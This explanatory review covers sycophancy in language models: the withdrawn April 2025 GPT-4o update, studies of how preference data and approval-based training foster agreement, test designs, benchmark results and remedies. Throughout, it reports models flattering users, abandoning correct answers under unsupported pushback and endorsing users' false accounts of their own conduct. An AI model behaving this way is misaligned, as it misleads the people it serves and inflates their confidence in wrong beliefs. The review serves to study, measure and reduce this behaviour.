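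Some kinds of sycophancy grew as Claude 2 trained against its reward model, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

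The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report measurements for each change separately. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but may not have caused it alone.

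OpenAI's usual tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. Trial users' approval was a poor check, because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly to win users' approval.

### How much preference data contributes

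Two studies from late 2026 question how much people's preferences contribute to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers, and in preference training it learns from comparisons of answers. The table shows the three models' average sycophancy scores.

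| What the test counts | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. But developers had used larger, preference-trained models to write much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models could have learned to agree with users from that data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and that larger models may differ.

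In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reexamined the preference data using a stricter definition of sycophancy, which counts agreement only if the user's claim doesn't deserve it. They first measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

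The datasets differed most on users' false claims about morality or relationships. The gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. This fits with people judging answers to their own questions more leniently, though the two projects also differ in other ways. For developers, this means that "human feedback" is too broad an explanation for the bias, which depends on who gives the feedback and what they are rating.

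Developers also use language models as judges, and the instructions given to these judges can accidentally favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with criteria for 20 values they had selected as likely to cause trouble. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasised the value, and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The difference is modest given how the values were selected, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

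### When agreeing is the rational choice

*Epistemic Traps*, from February 2026, argues that sycophancy can be a sensible response to a wrong picture of what people reward. In its model, an agent can agree with a user's false claim or correct it. People approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of correction with probability $p_H$. The agent can't learn these two numbers separately. It assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$, correction wins it with probability $1-\theta$. If it has agreed a share $\pi$ of the time, the value that best fits its experience is

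$$\theta=\pi\,p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

The agent agrees whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5. Suppose people approve of 80% of corrections and 60% of sycophantic answers. An agent that has always agreed sees 60% approval, infers that people would approve of only 40% of corrections, and keeps agreeing. An agent that has always corrected people sees 80% approval and keeps correcting them. For honesty to be the only stable outcome, people have to approve of most corrections and disapprove of most sycophantic answers ($p_H>0.5>p_S$). An agent that could learn both approval rates would need only $p_H>p_S$ to settle on honesty.

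*Epistemic Traps* tested this on six families of language models, which chose between agreeing with a user and correcting them while a record of recent approval built up in the prompt. Honest behaviour dominated only in the predicted region, and when both choices usually won approval, some runs got stuck agreeing. The models' weights didn't change during these tests. In ordinary RLHF, a learner can often compare scores for different answers to the same question, which would show that correcting scores higher. The trap could therefore cause sycophancy, but the experiment doesn't show that it occurs in RLHF.

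### Counting changed answers

A basic test needs questions with known answers. The tester asks each question neutrally and keeps those the model gets right. In a new conversation, the tester repeats each one with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is Lyon". The tester then measures the share of correct answers that become wrong.

Suppose a model answers 200 of 250 questions correctly, and 46 of those answers become wrong when the user states a wrong belief. The rate is 46/200, or 23%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the tester should repeat the neutral question, without the stated belief. If 8 of the 200 answers become wrong on the repeat, the stated belief accounts for about 19 of the 23 points.

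A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this test, so the tester adds cases in which the user is right. The table compares the model above with a hypothetical stubborn one.

| What the user does | What the model should do | First model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a wrong belief, 200 questions | Keep its correct answer | 46 changed | 10 changed |
| States the right answer, 200 questions | Keep its correct answer | 2 changed | 2 changed |
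| Rightly corrects the model, 50 questions | Change its wrong answer | 40 changed | 12 changed |

The better model for users depends on how often they are right. If users objected to every answer, the first model would lose 46 correct answers and gain 40, while the second, which changes its answers less often, would lose 10 and gain 12. If users objected to all the wrong answers but only a quarter of the correct ones, the first model would have a net gain of 28.5 correct answers on average, and the second 9.5.

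Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for users who object to everything. If $a$ is the share of answers that were right at first, $k$ the share of right answers the model gives up, and $c$ the share of wrong answers it repairs, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

Objections then help only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For the first model, that threshold is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.23), or about 78%. The model starts with 80% of its answers right, so objections slightly lower its accuracy.

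Lee also found that limiting the length of replies can distort the test. When the small model Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens to respond to "Are you sure?", it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The short limit had hidden most of the corrections. Testers should also score the final answer and ignore any opening concession, because another model, OLMo 2 7B, opened 80% of its long replies with one but gave up only 19.7% of its right answers.

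Wording affects the rate too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark SycEval, notes that each benchmark fixes its own number of turns, its own form of pushback and whether the user names an answer. It cites evidence that phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a tester should try several wordings before trusting a measured rate.

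Another control is to vary whether the user gives a reason. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models. The user proposed a wrong answer without support when a model was right, and supplied a reference note supporting the right answer when it was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers when the user offered no support and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the note. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

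When the user presented the same note as their own opinion, all four models corrected fewer mistakes. Qwen3-8B's correction rate fell to 40.0%. Models can therefore yield too easily to users who have no evidence and give too little weight to users who do.

### Giving up a correct answer

Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. In one test, a student submits a correct solution but insists it is wrong, because friends, the professor and the answer key all have a different result. The student asks where the mistake is and doesn't want to hear that the work looks right. The table shows results from October 2026 for seven of the models.

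| Model | Problems solved alone | Correct student work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

A model's skill at solving the problems poorly predicted whether it would reject correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but rejected far more correct solutions. To separate deference from lack of skill, Apostolakis and colleagues also calculated rejection rates for only the problems that each model had solved itself. On these, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of correct solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0%.

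The test did not include correct work with a neutral question, so some of these rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault. The student's message provides evidence as well as pressure, because a real answer key with a different result would be a good reason to doubt the work. Each model had only one attempt per problem, and the models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between the best and worst models is too large for chance to explain.

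### Endorsing a user's view of their own conduct

Questions about a quarrel or a career decision rarely have an agreed correct answer. The benchmark ELEPHANT, which Yang and colleagues used for the last row of their table, partly avoids this problem by using a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It includes 2,000 posts in which the community judged the poster to be at fault, and another 1,591 pairs that describe the same conflict once from each side. If a model tells both sides they were not at fault, its answer depends on who is speaking rather than on the facts, and a tester can see this without deciding who was right.

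The final versions of the three small models scored between 74% and 87% on ELEPHANT, averaged over several behaviours, including emotional validation and indirect advice. Sympathising with someone in distress is not a mistake, so the scores overstate how often the models misled anyone. Accepting a false account of what happened is closer to servility. In a sample of only ten posts by people at fault, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the poster's framing half the time when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

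Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a broader test, SycoDrift, with 3,298 messages from invented users. The messages cover users' beliefs about themselves and their work as well as moral and factual claims, and each is labeled for whether its claim deserves agreement. Across 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

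Putting a paragraph about the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science lowered the rate slightly, so extra text alone did not cause the rise. Developers whose products store memories about users should include realistic memories in their sycophancy tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that their profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in real use.

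### Carrying out a task that rests on a false premise

A user with a false belief often asks for help with something that makes sense only if the belief is true, without stating the belief or asking about it. The programmer who wanted to reinstall a package that was already there is an example. Sharma and colleagues built an early test of how assistants respond to such requests. They chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without comment.

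Simple versions of this test no longer separate the leading models. *Narration-of-Thought* includes short tests of whether a model accepts false premises, matches the user's opinions or gives way under pushback. It found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method, and attributes this to the tests having become too easy.

Models do much worse when the mistake is part of a realistic task. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, scored low on *BASIS*. By contrast, every model tested on *TrussTutor-Bench* found the faulty step at least 90% of the time when the student submitted flawed work and asked "Is my work correct?" The tasks in *TrussTutor-Bench* and *BASIS* are too different for a direct comparison, though.

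A developer can measure how often a model goes along with a mistake that it can recognise. The developer first asks the model whether each premise is true, and keeps the false ones that it recognises. The developer then sets a task that depends on each of these premises, without drawing attention to it, and counts the answers that accept the premise without comment. If the model recognises 100 false premises but accepts 35 of them in a task, it fails 35% of the time for reasons other than ignorance. The same tasks with true premises serve as a control, because a model that questions everything would also pass the main test. The set excludes fiction and thought experiments, because those users know that the premise is false.

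### What sycophancy does to people's judgment

A model that agrees with people can mislead them even if they reason well and everything it tells them is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with a person who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The person sees evidence $d_0$, settles on a hypothesis $h^*$ and tells the model. The model replies with an example $d_1$ that fits $h^*$, which the person mistakes for a fair sample of the world.

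Suppose a hidden rule decides which sets of three numbers are allowed. The person thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers". For simplicity, say the narrow rule allows 10 sets and the broad rule allows 100, including those 10. The person suggests the narrow rule, and the assistant offers 8, 10, 12. A random draw would produce that set ten times as often under the narrow rule, so the person's confidence in it rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. If the broad rule is correct, a random example from it would have ruled out the narrow rule 90% of the time.

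Averaged over many such people, nothing has been learned:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\big]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

In the example, half the people suggest the narrow rule and end up 91% sure of it. The other half suggest the broad rule and get a random set of even numbers. One in ten of them sees a set that fits the narrow rule and also becomes 91% sure of that rule, while the rest rule it out. Average confidence in the narrow rule is still 50%, but almost everyone is more certain than before. Their only mistake is about how the assistant chose its examples.

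Batista and Griffiths then ran a version of this game with 557 people. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, and the true rule was "all even numbers". Over three rounds, participants told an assistant based on GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were, and the assistant showed them another set of numbers.

| How the assistant chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
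| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary assistant found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and they became more confident. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if every dropout had failed, about 25% of that group would have found the rule. People who saw confirming examples and people who saw contradicting ones did not differ significantly in how often they found the rule, but they did differ significantly in confidence.

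It is less clear that the ordinary assistant was being sycophantic, since it may have continued an obvious pattern or taken the person's guess as a request for matching examples. In a fifth group, the assistant had instructions to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of people found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than flattery. The game was also abstract and had low stakes, so people may respond differently when the subject is their health or their marriage.

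Batista and Griffiths describe two controlled studies on more personal subjects. Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that participants rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts and found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were in the right.

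People liked the sycophantic models in both studies. Rathje's participants rated the answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, and Cheng's trusted the model more and thought it less biased. A developer who trains on such ratings will reward the harmful answers. Collecting ratings only after people have seen the consequences, as with the simulated shopping assistant, would help with purchases but less with quarrels, where people may never learn that they were wrong.

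### Remedies and their side effects

One remedy is to train a model to keep its correct answers, which Ma and colleagues tried with four small models on four sets of questions. The models gave up correct answers less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 they also became worse at accepting genuine evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave up fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing a reference note fell by 54. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, became more likely to give up correct answers on all four sets.

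Training on both skills at once worked better. On questions about obscure people and things, Llama 3.1 8B gave up its correct answers 47 points less often and corrected its mistakes about 14 points more often. But joint training still failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both kinds of change, which may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other.

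Changing a model's internal activity while it runs had a similar side effect. Lee tested Qwen3-4B answering without reasoning first, and found an adjustment that reduced the share of correct answers it gave up from 6.1% to zero. The same adjustment cut the share of wrong answers it repaired from 13.8% to 1.5%, so its accuracy stayed the same. Instructing the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference. Letting it write a full reply helped more than either method, although it also gave up somewhat more correct answers.

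Prompts that tell models how to reason have had mixed results. The method in *Narration-of-Thought*, which structures how a model reasons about ethical questions, reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptance of the poster's framing from five of ten posts to none. But GPT-5.4-nano, which had passed the false-premise tests with ordinary reasoning, accepted some false premises with the method. Both results come from very small samples.

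Better reward models could address the problem during training. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model favour truthful answers more by adding a user's request for them to each conversation it scored. Without that request, on the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time from 4,096 candidates written by a model instructed to be sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have picked one only about 25% of the time, when no candidate was truthful.

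For products with memory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the user's profile out when a task calls for factual correction. They didn't test this remedy, but the profile had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the question. Inappropriate agreement was then 2.4 points above normal instead of 7. Leaving the profile out might also remove information that the model should take into account, such as an allergy.

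After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trial users like the model. That policy could have stopped the April update, since some testers had already noticed that something was wrong. But if the new tests measure only how often a model abandons correct answers, a model that ignores users who are right would also pass.
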